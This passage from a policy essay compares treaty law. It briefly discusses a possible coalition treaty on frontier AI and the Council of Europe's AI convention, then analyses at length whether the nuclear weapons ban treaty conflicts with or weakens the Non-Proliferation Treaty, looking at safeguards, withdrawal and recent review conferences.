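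The drafters could prevent this with a conflict clause, an article that determines which obligation prevails when two treaties conflict. If the clause exempted information that a member had received in confidence, Canada could keep both promises, but the coalition would lose early notice of incidents at American laboratories, some of the incidents its members most need to hear about. A clause giving priority to the coalition treaty would not protect Canada from American complaints, because the United States would not have agreed to it. Opponents of the nuclear ban consider its conflict clause part of the problem.

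### How little unity there is to lose

A treaty can fragment only common rules that already exist or would otherwise emerge. Few exist now. Hoxtell cites an OECD database of more than 1,300 national and international AI policies, the vast majority of them non-binding, and describes global AI governance as a fragmented and politically charged regime complex. Csernatoni lists twenty examples of AI governance initiatives, only three of them under laws and binding regulations: the EU's AI Act, the Council of Europe's convention and Chinese rules on labelling AI-generated content. The superpowers also have separate projects. The United States leads Pax Silica, a grouping on AI supply chains, and China is promoting its own world AI organization.

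This variety is not unusual. In *Governance Fragmentation*, Biermann, van Driel and colleagues find fragmentation at all levels of political institutions, from local administrations up. So the existence of several AI institutions is weak evidence that something has gone wrong.

Turbov disputes that AI governance is as divided as it looks. His project analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including the UN, NATO and the African Union, covering a decade. He found that the bodies were converging on priorities such as algorithmic accountability and data protection, though he had expected the documents to split along geopolitical lines. He thinks this convergence will last longer because it came from shared problems and not from negotiation. If he is right, a coalition treaty would do little to disrupt it. But governments can easily agree on priorities, and his list does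 not include limits on frontier development, on which they disagree much more sharply.

Critics could accept all this and still object that a coalition treaty would be binding, so it could create legal conflicts like Canada's in the example above. Most of the existing texts are voluntary, and a government breaks no law by following one voluntary text rather than another. The objection is reasonable, but it supports careful drafting more than it supports having no treaty. It also matters less if the alternative is another decade of voluntary texts.

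### The Council of Europe's convention

The closest existing case is the AI convention that the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2024. It requires parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights and democracy, and to assess the risks that AI systems pose to both. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, it had 21 signatories in October 2026 and one ratification, by the European Union in May. Fifteen of the signatories are Council of Europe member states, and the others are the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay.

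The convention is not in force because it lacks the five ratifications it needs, including three from Council of Europe member states. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, since the EU is not a member state. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately, so the three would have to come from signatories such as Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. After the fifth ratification, the convention would take more than three months to enter into force.

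The United States signed the convention in September 2024, under Joe Biden. GPPi's *Anchoring Global AI Governance* (2026), a policy brief also by Hoxtell, warns that other states may follow the United States in staying out. A superpower helped to write the convention, so it did not begin as a coalition treaty. But if it enters into force and the United States doesn't ratify it, its parties will include neither superpower, and it will be much like a coalition treaty.

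Governments may be slow to ratify the convention for reasons other than opposition. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article, reports an analysis by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a binding treaty but so far works mainly as a signal, and governments gain a good reputation as soon as they sign. Ratification may require new domestic rules. It would also create a Conference of the Parties to interpret the convention and review how states carry it out, and some governments may not be in a hurry to have one. A coalition treaty could stall for the same reasons, and would then neither unify the rules nor fragment them much.

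The convention overlaps with the EU's AI Act, but the two were meant to fit together. Hoxtell reports that the Commission deliberately slowed the talks until it had a formal mandate from the member states, and made sure that compliance with the Act would satisfy the convention. Under Article 27, EU members apply EU rules to each other, as long as this does not undermine the convention's purpose. When the EU ratified, it declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through the Act. The two overlap without conflict, with the Act setting detailed rules and the convention extending the principles to other countries.

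Making the convention compatible with the Act weakened the convention. Many EU governments preferred wide participation to a demanding text, partly because the Act already bound their own companies. Other parties may regulate companies less strictly. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles to private actors in full, while Ukraine promised "other appropriate measures". Campaign groups warned during the talks that leaving out companies would make the treaty largely symbolic.

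The convention and a coalition treaty on frontier AI would overlap little. The convention excludes national defence and generally does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Most of the proposed limits on training would fall within these exclusions. Article 22 also lets parties give wider protection than the convention requires, so a treaty would not contradict the convention simply by being stricter.

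### Whether a partial treaty can become the template

Supporters of a coalition treaty can reply that somebody has to draft the rules first, and that other states may adopt them later. GPPi applies this reasoning to the Council of Europe's convention, arguing that sustained EU involvement could help prevent AI governance from dividing further into competing blocs. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, makes a related case for small coalitions as protection against fragmented supply chains. But the coalitions Liu describes mostly share production and bargaining power, so their success would be little evidence about whether common rules spread.

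Rules written by one group of countries have spread to others before. GPPi points to the Council of Europe's treaties on cybercrime and data protection, which both reached countries outside Europe. Turbov notes that the OECD's AI principles were non-binding in 2019 and had become a baseline endorsed by the G20 by 2024. China belongs to the G20 but not to the OECD, so it endorsed principles it had not drafted.

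Neither precedent shows that a text can spread without a superpower behind it. The United States belongs to the OECD, and it helped negotiate the cybercrime convention and ratified it in 2006. That convention had spread widely by 2024, but the UN General Assembly still adopted a rival one that year, sponsored by Russia, which had never joined the first.

The AI convention has attracted some interest beyond Europe. Uruguay signed in 2025, and Hoxtell reports that Brazil, Chile, Ghana and South Korea were among the states interested in becoming observers. He suggests that if a few important states ratify, others may follow to gain a seat in the Conference of the Parties, because the first parties will write its procedures. But having to accept procedures that smaller states had already settled could deter a superpower from joining later.

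Rules on admission matter too. Article 31 restricts who can join the convention, though Hoxtell describes it as open to any state. A country such as China, which is outside the Council of Europe and did not take part in the negotiations, can join only by invitation, after the convention enters into force and with the unanimous consent of its parties. One of Hoxtell's interviewees said American officials had wanted the convention to cover national security partly so that governments such as China's could not join without accepting limits in that area. A coalition that wanted its treaty to become a global template would have to drop the veto over new members, and probably accept some that its founders distrust.

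## The legal charge that the nuclear ban undermines the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The nuclear ban addresses a subject that the NPT, an older treaty with more members, already covered. Opponents say that the ban's text conflicts with the NPT's and that the ban has divided the governments that have to make the NPT work. Lawyers can check the legal claim by comparing the two texts, but the political claim depends on the record of nuclear diplomacy, including the NPT review conferences that have failed since 2017.

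### The NPT's bargain

The NPT divides its members into two classes. It recognizes the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had tested nuclear weapons before 1967. Under Article I, they promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone. The other members promise not to acquire them under Article II and accept safeguards under Article III. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that these members do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In exchange, Article IV recognizes their right to civil nuclear technology as long as they keep their non-proliferation promises.

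They also obtained Article VI, which commits every party "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on an early end to the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, but sets no deadline. Thakur (2018) calls its legal strength contentious and arguably weak. In a non-binding advisory opinion in 1996, however, the judges of the International Court of Justice agreed unanimously that states must pursue such negotiations and bring them to a conclusion. The legal scholar Treasa Dunworth cites that finding in the American Society of International Law's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*.

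The five powers say they are carrying out Article VI gradually, by reducing their arsenals as security conditions allow. The ban's supporters see it as a way of implementing the article.

### What the ban prohibits

The ban places the same prohibitions on every party. Under Article 1, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), each party undertakes never to develop, test, make, possess, transfer, receive, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. It also may not let another state station them on its territory, or assist, encourage or induce anyone to do what the treaty forbids. A nuclear-armed state may join after destroying its weapons, or join first and then destroy them under a plan that the other parties approve, but none has done either. The ban had 75 parties when its first review conference ended in December 2026, according to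 The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, and all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting.

Much of the ban goes beyond the NPT. Nystuen, Egeland and Hugo (2018) point out in *The TPNW*, a report for the Norwegian Academy of International Law, that the NPT addresses neither the use of nuclear weapons nor deterrence, the policy of threatening to use them to prevent an attack. The ban forbids parties from making that threat or asking an ally to keep nuclear weapons on their behalf.

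In October 2018 the five recognized nuclear powers responded jointly to the ban in the *P5 Joint Statement on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, published by the UK government. They wrote that the ban "contradicts, and risks undermining, the NPT", but did not identify the articles they thought were in conflict. Anyone can check the claim of contradiction by comparing the two treaties, but the claim that the ban "risks undermining" the NPT is a forecast about the ban's effects.

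Two treaties conflict in the strict sense when a state that belongs to both cannot obey both. A treaty with tighter limits does not conflict in this way with a more permissive one. If a country promises one neighbour to keep its speed limit at or below 100 km/h and another to keep it at or below 80, it can keep both promises by choosing 80. It is harder to test whether treaties conflict in the looser sense, in which one contradicts the policy or spirit of another.

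### Article 18 and which treaty prevails

Under Article 18, carrying out the ban "shall not prejudice" obligations from earlier agreements "where those obligations are consistent with the Treaty". Critics infer that the ban prevails over any NPT obligation inconsistent with it. The State Department lawyer Alexandra Perina, in *The Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty*, reads the article this way and says that the United States completely rejects it. Dutch delegates, who cast the only vote against the ban, complained that the text put it "above the NPT". Lawfare's *Revisiting the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* reports that legal experts have read the ban to "subordinate" the older treaty.

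The drafting history supports the critics' reading. The first draft, quoted by Brixey-Williams in *The legal implications of the nuclear ban*, stated that the ban "does not affect the rights and obligations" of states under the NPT. Because of the word "rights", a nuclear-weapon state could have joined the ban, claimed that the NPT gave it a right to its arsenal, and kept its weapons. Most delegations found this unacceptable, according to *The Relationship of the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, and the conference instead adopted wording based on the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty. So the drafters intended the ban to prevail over the NPT among the ban's own parties.

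Article 18 of the ban matters less than it seems to, because the Vienna Convention's rules on successive treaties would lead to much the same result without it. The ban would prevail between Austria and Mexico, which belong to both treaties, but Austria could not cite it to justify breaking an NPT promise to the United States. Chatham House, a British research institute, relies on these rules in its reply to the critics. Perina accepts that Article 18 cannot change what a ban party owes to an NPT member outside the ban, though she expects disputes over interpretation.

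Critics can still argue that the drafters could have made the ban subject to the NPT. But the five powers could then have tried to join the ban without disarming, which would have defeated its purpose.

Article 18 has a practical effect only if the ban forbids a state to carry out an NPT obligation, and Nystuen and colleagues find it difficult to think of one. The NPT requires non-nuclear-weapon states to refuse nuclear weapons, accept safeguards and pursue disarmament, and the ban is compatible with all three duties. *The Relationship of the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* compares this with the law on anti-personnel mines, where a 1996 protocol allows some uses and a 1997 convention bans the mines entirely. A state that has joined both must follow the convention and cannot cite the protocol to justify using mines.

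Perina's most practical example is removing another country's warheads. If North Korea agreed to give up its arsenal, the NPT would allow one of the five recognized nuclear powers to take custody of the weapons and dismantle them. The ban prohibits all transfers and any assistance with them, so a country that had joined it might have to refuse to help. Nystuen and colleagues reply that warheads need not change hands, and cite experts who think the people who assembled them should take them apart. That works for an orderly disarmament, but it is a weaker answer in a crisis where warheads have to be moved quickly, such as the terrorist threat Perina mentions. In such a crisis the ban would make a useful operation harder, though the treaties still would not conflict, because the NPT permits these transfers without requiring them.

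Nobody disputes that the ban contradicts nuclear deterrence, so the five powers were right if they meant that. Nystuen and colleagues say that the ban's supporters would have been disappointed if it did not. An American ally that joined the ban could no longer host US nuclear weapons or support their use in its defence. But the NPT does not require these arrangements, which are part of alliance policy.

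The 2018 statement also presents gradual disarmament as the best way to a world without nuclear weapons. Russia had gone further in 2017, telling a UN committee that a ban belonged to the final stage of disarmament. Nystuen and colleagues find little support for this in Article VI, which does not set an order for the measures states should take. They add that the conventions on biological and chemical weapons prohibited those weapons before states had destroyed them. The ban therefore conflicts more clearly with the nuclear powers' preferred way of carrying out the NPT than with the NPT itself.

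### The safeguards dispute

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the NPT's standard requirement, a state declares all its nuclear material and the IAEA checks that none goes to weapons. Most experts agree that these checks are not enough to detect a secret programme. The Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement from the 1990s, gives inspectors more information and wider access so that they can look for undeclared material and facilities.

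Articles 3 and 4 of the ban set safeguards rules that depend on a state's nuclear history and on what it has already accepted.

| State joining the ban | What the NPT requires | What the ban requires |
|---|---|---|
| No nuclear weapons and no safeguards agreement | Conclude a comprehensive agreement | Conclude a comprehensive agreement |
| No nuclear weapons, with a comprehensive agreement only | Keep the agreement | Keep the agreement |
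| No nuclear weapons, with an agreement and the Additional Protocol | Keep the agreement | Keep both |
| One of the five recognized nuclear powers | No safeguards, though they accept some voluntarily | Disarm, and accept safeguards that can also detect undeclared material |

Critics object that the ban does not require every party to adopt the Additional Protocol. Carlson (2021), in *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons and the Safeguards Standard*, expected the drafters to give all parties the strongest safeguards and was surprised that they set two standards. Newell Highsmith and Mallory Stewart wrote in the journal *Survival* in 2018 that NPT members had spent 25 years promoting the protocol and that the ban treaty "risks undoing that work". Perina says the text was a compromise to accommodate important supporters of the ban that had not adopted the protocol. She fears it could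 weaken the protocol's position as the accepted standard under the NPT.

Perina compares Iran with the United States to argue that the ban's safeguards rules are unfair. If both joined, Iran would need only a comprehensive safeguards agreement, while the United States would face a higher standard. The example is hypothetical because Iran has not signed the ban. Under the NPT, though, Iran must accept comprehensive safeguards and the United States need not accept any. The ban would at least require safeguards of both. Supporters also defend the higher standard for former nuclear powers, arguing that these countries could more easily hide material or rebuild weapons.

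The ban does not lower the NPT's legal standard. The 2010 NPT review conference encouraged all parties to adopt the protocol, but called this "the sovereign decision of any State". The UN Security Council had only "called on" states to adopt it the year before. Giorgou, in *Safeguards Provisions in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, notes that the conference used stronger words for comprehensive agreements than for the protocol. She facilitated the ban's safeguards negotiations while advising the Irish government, so she had a stake in the result. Chatham House also concludes that the ban adopts the NPT's current standard and exceeds it for states that already have the protocol.

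It is less certain how much the duty to keep the protocol adds. Nystuen and colleagues think that the NPT would probably let a state withdraw from the protocol. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes that a state is in any case legally bound by a protocol it has concluded. The ban's wording may also leave a gap. Article 3(1) protects the safeguards in force "at the time of entry into force of this Treaty", while Article 3(2) refers to its entry into force "for that State Party". Read literally, Article 3(1) protects only what a state had accepted by January 2021, when the ban took effect. A state that adopted the protocol in 2023 might be free to drop it without breaching the ban. Supporters usually read the article more broadly, and the parties could settle the point at one of their meetings.

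The critics' objection is stronger when it concerns the treaty's political message. Giorgou reports that delegates proposed language encouraging states to upgrade their safeguards, but met strong opposition. The final text allows for "additional relevant instruments" but does not name the Additional Protocol. A government that does not want the protocol could cite this omission, although it could already cite the NPT, which does not require the protocol either.

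Giorgou also reports the argument that a mandatory protocol would have exceeded the conference's mandate by making a voluntary commitment compulsory. This is a weak defence, since Article 3 makes the protocol compulsory for every state that already has it.

The ban also gives some states more time, as Giorgou concedes. A country that joins the NPT today has 18 months from the deposit of its accession to bring a comprehensive agreement into force. Under the ban it has 21 months, because the 18 months start when the ban takes effect for that country, 90 days after it deposits its ratification. The extra time makes no legal difference to a state in both treaties, because its NPT deadline is consistent with the ban and the ban's Article 18 therefore leaves it in place.

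Carlson also points out that a nuclear-armed state that joined before disarming could wait until it had destroyed its weapons to negotiate safeguards on its civilian material, which might give it years to hide some. Giorgou and Nystuen and colleagues reply that the other parties could demand safeguards earlier as part of the disarmament plan. However, the treaty doesn't require them to. This gap will not matter until a nuclear-armed state joins, and even then it would not weaken the NPT, which requires no safeguards from the five recognized nuclear powers.

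Egeland, Hugo and colleagues (2018) argue in *The nuclear weapons ban treaty and the non-proliferation regime* that the two treaties are compatible and that later meetings of the ban's parties can deal with technical problems. Three of the four also wrote the Norwegian Academy report, which was supported by New Zealand, a party to the ban, so the two publications are not independent confirmation. The parties' ability to fix problems is also limited. Two-thirds of them could adopt an amendment requiring the protocol, but it would bind only the states that ratified it, and those most opposed to the protocol could decline to ratify.

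### Leaving the NPT under cover of the ban

France raised a different problem at the UN in October 2017, saying that the ban gave states a chance to leave the NPT while "outwardly and without verification displaying commitment to disarmament". The worry is that a government could leave the treaty that constrains it, join one with fewer powerful members, and present itself as a supporter of disarmament.

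France was wrong that such a state would escape verification. Article 3 of the ban requires at least a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and joining the ban does not change the NPT's conditions for withdrawal. These agreements normally last only while a state remains in the NPT, so a country that left to build a bomb would usually lose its safeguards. If it had also joined the ban, it would still have to maintain them, and Article 1 of the ban would still prohibit it from developing the bomb. To escape these duties lawfully, it would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with three under the NPT. If it was at war when the notice expired, it would remain bound until the war ended.

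The country could still find a loophole by leaving the NPT and letting its safeguards lapse before it joined the ban. It might then claim to be a new party without a safeguards agreement and take up to 21 months to conclude one. Whether this would work depends on how the parties read the date in Article 3(1). Read literally, the article would require a country that had safeguards in January 2021 to keep them. Supporters prefer a more generous reading, which protects the safeguards in force when each state joins, but that reading would leave the loophole open. Even so, the country would first have to leave the NPT openly, which would alarm its neighbours whether or not it joined the ban.

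So the protection the ban could offer is political, and its value would depend on whether other governments accepted the excuse. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003, before the ban existed, and then built nuclear weapons. Thakur notes that NPT review conferences have been unable to settle North Korea's legal status, and that a UN website still listed it as a party. A government willing to accept North Korea's degree of isolation would have little need for the ban. One that cared more about its reputation might value the excuse, but it would have to explain why it had left a treaty whose "full and effective implementation" the ban's preamble describes as vital.

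### Whether ban parties have left the NPT or weakened their safeguards

None of the ban's parties appears to have left the NPT. The *Briefing Note on NPT TPNW Complementarity*, from the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, says that every party to the ban also belongs to the NPT. The campaign promotes the ban, but other evidence supports its claim. In 2017 Dunworth listed five states outside the NPT: India, Israel, Pakistan, North Korea and South Sudan. None was among the 74 parties to the ban that the James Martin Center listed in March 2026. Neither source would show a very recent withdrawal, but a state must notify all the other NPT parties and the UN Security Council three months before it leaves, so a departure would be hard to miss.

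At the ban's review conference in December 2026, participants affirmed that the ban complements the NPT, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*. Such a declaration is easy to make, and the critics do not claim that supporters want to destroy the NPT. States' actions on inspections are more useful evidence.

The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* found that by the end of 2024 only four states lacked a comprehensive safeguards agreement: Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Somalia and South Sudan. None was a party to the ban in March 2026, although Equatorial Guinea had signed it. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs counted 188 NPT parties with safeguards agreements in force at the end of 2024. These figures give no sign that the ban has led states to abandon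 basic safeguards.

The Monitor's figures are less informative about the Additional Protocol. They show 47 states with a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no protocol, a number that did not change over the latest year. That standstill is consistent with Highsmith and Stewart's fear that the ban would undo efforts to spread the protocol. But the states that blocked a universal requirement in the ban negotiations had already opposed one under the NPT, so they probably would have held out anyway. The critics would have better evidence if a government had planned to adopt the protocol and gave the ban as its reason for stopping, but Perina does not name one.

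## The political charge and the record of nuclear diplomacy since 2017

Critics say that since 2017 the nuclear ban treaty has split the NPT's members into camps, made each camp less willing to compromise, and put more pressure on democracies than on Russia or China. Such a split would matter even if every member kept its NPT promises, because the members have few ways of acting together. They meet at a review conference roughly every five years and try to adopt a final document by consensus, so a single government can block it. They last adopted one in 2010.

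### How a ban could divide the members

Before 2017 a government without nuclear weapons could complain about slow disarmament and still accept American nuclear protection. Norway, the Netherlands and Japan did, and they could suggest compromises to both sides. Once the ban existed, each government had to decide whether to join it. For an American ally, joining would have meant giving up that protection. No member of NATO joined. Sweden, not yet a member, voted for the text in 2017, commissioned an inquiry into the consequences of joining, and announced in 2019 that it would not sign.

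Critics think the nuclear ban treaty pushed governments further apart by making them choose whether to join. Those that refused had to defend deterrence in public, and those that joined had less reason to accept an NPT document that treated deterrence as normal.

This is the split between democratic allies that George Perkovich expected in 2017, although he held the nuclear-armed states largely responsible for the ban. Even if those states were largely to blame for it, the ban could still have done serious damage.

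Perkovich's view does matter, however, for judging what would have happened without the ban. If the nuclear powers had behaved the same way, the same governments would still have been frustrated, and they would probably have taken their complaints to the review conferences, where any of them could block a final document.

### Why the pressure would fall unevenly

The ban's supporters hope to make nuclear weapons shameful by persuading voters, parliaments and the press, as campaigners did with landmines. They don't expect to disarm anyone by legal force. The British nuclear policy analyst Matthew Harries has pointed out that this pressure affects democracies more than Russia or China. An organized campaign is harder to ignore for a government in London or Berlin than for one in Moscow or Beijing. If the campaign succeeded, Western governments might give up weapons, or refuse to host American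 ones, and get nothing in return. Russia would then have less reason to negotiate.

There is some evidence that the pressure falls more heavily on democracies. Melissa Parke, head of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), said in December 2026 that the ban's first review conference had influenced the nuclear powers. Her examples were a British inquiry into nuclear test veterans and a wider French law on compensation for test victims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure*. An Italian partner of ICAN used the same conference to press the Italian government over the American warheads in Italy, according to PeaceLink's *Proibizione armi nucleari*.

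However, the British and French measures concern the victims of past tests, and their timing is weak evidence that the conference caused them. Meanwhile, France has announced an expansion of its nuclear programme, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), and Britain is raising the ceiling on its warhead stockpile, according to Rauf's *The Bomb Wins Again* (2026). Several NATO countries that host American nuclear bombs are buying or upgrading aircraft to carry them.

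American allies have also become less willing to observe the ban's meetings. Germany, Norway, Belgium and the Netherlands sent observers to the first meeting of the ban's parties in 2022. Neither Japan nor any NATO member observed the 2026 conference, according to the Japanese news agency Jiji (*核禁条約、再検討会議が閉幕*). The ban's influence on allied governments may be fading, or Russia's war in Ukraine may have made association with the ban politically damaging.

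So the pressure seems to have fallen mostly on democracies, but it has not changed their nuclear forces. The harm Harries describes depends on the campaign working, so a critic who calls the ban useless can't also expect it to disarm the West. That critic could still argue that the ban strains alliances, since allied governments have to spend effort resisting it. This harm is smaller and, to the extent that it exists, falls on NATO more than on the NPT.

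### What blocked agreement in 2015, 2022 and 2026

The last three NPT review conferences ended without a final document, the first time three in a row have done so. Goodman (2026) observes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that each deadlocked over a single regional issue.

| Conference | Dispute that prevented agreement | Governments on either side | What the last draft said about the ban |
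|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | A proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction | The United States, Britain and Canada objected; Arab states wanted it | Nothing, since the ban did not exist |
| 2022 | References to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine | Russia alone objected | Acknowledged its adoption, entry into force and first meeting |
| 2026 | A statement that Iran can never acquire nuclear weapons | The United States insisted on it; Iran refused | Mentioned it without endorsing it |

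The 2015 dispute dated back to 1995, when the NPT's members extended the treaty indefinitely. Rauf describes how a resolution on the Middle East helped persuade Arab states to agree. The resolution called for a zone free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and for every state in the region to join the NPT, which Israel has never done. The 2015 draft would have set a deadline for a conference on the zone. The United States blocked consensus because of this proposal, and CIRGOM, a research centre at Laval University in Quebec, reports that Britain and Canada could not agree to the conditions either.

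The ban cannot have caused that failure, although the movement behind it was already active. By the end of the 2015 conference, more than a hundred governments had endorsed an Austrian pledge to fill the "legal gap" on nuclear weapons. The failure may, however, have contributed to the ban. The rejected draft had recommended a UN working group on legal measures for disarmament. The General Assembly set one up anyway, and in 2016 the group recommended that states negotiate a prohibition.

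The 2022 conference is a better test because the ban was in force by then. The draft document contained a paragraph on the ban, and the United States, Britain and France were ready to let the document pass even though they strongly opposed the treaty. Russia also opposes the ban, but it broke consensus over Ukraine, objecting to passages about the Zaporizhzhia plant, which its troops had occupied a few months earlier.

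The 2026 conference met during a war. American and Israeli forces had bombed Iranian nuclear facilities that were under IAEA safeguards in June 2025, and there were further strikes between February and April 2026. In *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, Flatoff and Kimball (2026) cite anonymous diplomats who said the American delegation insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran refused, and complained that the draft no longer condemned the attacks.

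The conference president, Vietnam's ambassador Do Hung Viet, chose not to put the draft to a decision, so nobody had to block it formally. The United States then proposed adopting only the paragraphs on improving the review process, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). France and Japan supported this, but Russia and China opposed it, as did Iran, according to Chatham House.

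Chatham House thinks another dispute might have wrecked the conference if Iran had not. It mentions North Korea's weapons and the Zaporizhzhia plant, but not the ban. None of the governments that blocked agreement in the three years is a party to the ban, although Iran voted for its text in 2017. If joining the ban had made states less willing to compromise in the NPT, some of the states that joined might have refused the weak drafts of 2022 and 2026, but none did so publicly.

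### The paragraph on the ban in the 2026 draft

A dispute can use up goodwill even if it doesn't break up a conference, and the ban caused one in 2026. Paragraph 73 of the revised draft of 13 May noted the ban's existence. Two days later France said it could not accept the reference, and the United States also objected, according to *Into the Final Week* by the Arms Control Association, an American group that supports disarmament. The association called this approach "unnecessarily confrontational", since the paragraph did not endorse the treaty. Rauf says France had been pressing other governments to keep their distance from the ban.

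The reference to the ban stayed in the final text. Rauf writes that it "barely" survived, and the news agency IPS noted how little there was about the ban in that text. But delegates removed many other things during the four weeks, including calls for a successor to New START, the American-Russian arms treaty that had expired in February. They also dropped paragraphs on North Korea and on the American nuclear weapons stationed in allied countries. By that measure, the ban was easier to compromise on than several older disputes. The comparison is limited, because acknowledging that a treaty exists commits nobody to anything, whereas a call for new negotiations would.

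On the last day, the American representative said his delegation had been ready to join consensus on the final draft. In *Concluding remarks*, her closing statement as head of the French delegation, Lazar-Sury (2026) called the same draft "a very good basis for building consensus". A week earlier, France had described the paragraph on the ban as unacceptable, so its objection looks more like a bargaining position than a fixed limit.

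The two statements are not proof, though. A delegation that expects a draft to fail can safely praise it and leave the blame to someone else. Because Viet never put the text forward, no government had to show whether it would have accepted the reference to the ban. The 2022 conference is somewhat better evidence, since no other government there joined Russia in objecting.

### Whether the camps hardened

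The nuclear powers took a harder line on disarmament in 2026 than in earlier decades. In 2000 they had given an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. In 2026, according to Flatoff and Kimball, the five powers worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft, despite their quarrels. Rauf reports that the American delegation closed by saying that the NPT was a non-proliferation treaty and not a disarmament treaty. Article VI, however, requires negotiations on disarmament.

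Critics of the ban would predict this, but other developments would also explain it. New START expired without a replacement, China is building weapons quickly, and Russia has threatened European states with nuclear attack during the war in Ukraine. A nuclear power worried about these developments would probably resist new commitments even without the ban.

The disputes also don't divide states neatly into members and non-members of the ban. Canada, a NATO member that has not joined, told the nuclear-weapon states to "honour their word" after the American remark. Western European governments clashed with Russia over Ukraine. China, which like the United States has not joined the ban, criticized nuclear arrangements inside NATO, as did many non-aligned states.

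On 21 May the Netherlands and other states proposed holding two preparatory meetings instead of three before the next review conference, and moving that conference to 2030. Rauf suspects that the proposal was partly meant to undermine support for the ban. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, treats it only as a surprising move without enough backing. Rauf gives no direct evidence of the motive, but his suspicion shows how mistrust over the ban can make even a proposal about meeting dates look like an attack.

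Elbahtimy also noticed that many of the NPT's traditional supporters had become indifferent to the final draft because so little remained in it. The ban might have contributed to this, since governments that can express their views on disarmament through another treaty have less to lose when the NPT conference fails. However, Chatham House found that non-nuclear states remained engaged and vocal, and they successfully defended language supporting the nuclear test ban against American objections. It is hard to tell whether the indifferent states had lost interest in the NPT or only in a poor draft.

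The number of failures is also weaker evidence than it seems. Before the ban, the NPT's members held nine review conferences, and four of them, in 1980, 1990, 2005 and 2015, ended without a final declaration. This count treats 1995 as a success because members agreed to extend the treaty, though they failed to agree on a review of it. If each conference had the same four-in-nine chance of failing, two failures in a row would happen about 20% of the time. That is not rare enough to suggest that something changed in 2017, and there have been only two conferences since. The divide between states with and without nuclear weapons is also older than the ban. MP-IDSA's *NPT Review Conference 2026*, from an Indian defence institute, says that one of the failures before 1995 already reflected a growing split between the two groups.

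The record therefore shows that none of the three conferences broke down over the ban, but it doesn't rule out that the ban did damage. Without the ban, a group of middle-ground governments might have had more influence with both sides in 2026, or the nuclear powers might have offered more to prevent one. A private record showing that the ban led a government to refuse a compromise it had been willing to make before 2017 would be much stronger evidence of harm.

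### Studies of the ban's effects

Michael Hamel-Green, an Australian researcher on nuclear-weapon-free zones, looked for early effects of the ban in *The Nuclear Ban Treaty and 2018 Disarmament Forums* (2018). He followed the debate over the ban through that year's multilateral disarmament meetings, including the session that prepared for the next NPT review conference, and compared that debate with the opponents' predictions. He saw little sign that the ban had disrupted those meetings.

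This reading of diplomatic debates comes from a scholar sympathetic to the treaty and covers one year, more than two years before the ban entered into force. Statements in open meetings are also weak evidence of what governments refuse to do in private. Some of the forums had little progress left to disrupt. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, the UN's negotiating body for disarmament treaties, has been stuck since the mid-1990s on a proposed ban on making nuclear material for weapons, so a new treaty could hardly slow those talks down.

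Harald Müller and Carmen Wunderlich, two German arms control scholars, argued in *Nuclear Disarmament without the Nuclear-Weapon States* (2020) that opponents exaggerate the danger to the NPT, and that supporters exaggerate what the ban can do for disarmament while the nuclear-armed states stay outside. Each exaggeration reinforces the other. If supporters say the ban will make deterrence illegitimate, opponents have more reason to treat it as a threat, and their alarm helps supporters present the ban as powerful.

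In *The Global Nuclear Order and the Crisis of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (2021), the same two authors and Jana Baldus place the ban within a wider crisis and ask whether polarization among the NPT's members is a cause or a symptom of it. If it is both, a division that began with the failure to disarm may now make it harder for members to agree on anything else, including inspections that nearly all of them want. On that account, the ban is mostly a product of the polarization, but critics can still argue that it gave the two sides something new to fight over.

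These studies rely on the judgement of people who know the diplomacy well. None can compare the NPT with an otherwise identical treaty whose members never adopted a ban, so their findings are more useful for doubting confident claims on either side than for measuring the ban's effect.

### The supporters' replies

Austria, Ireland, Mexico and several other states led the campaign for the ban. Austria, like other supporters, presents the ban as a way to carry out Article VI of the NPT. The Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt, one of the ban's architects, has said that opponents blame the ban for a loss of credibility that the nuclear powers brought on themselves.

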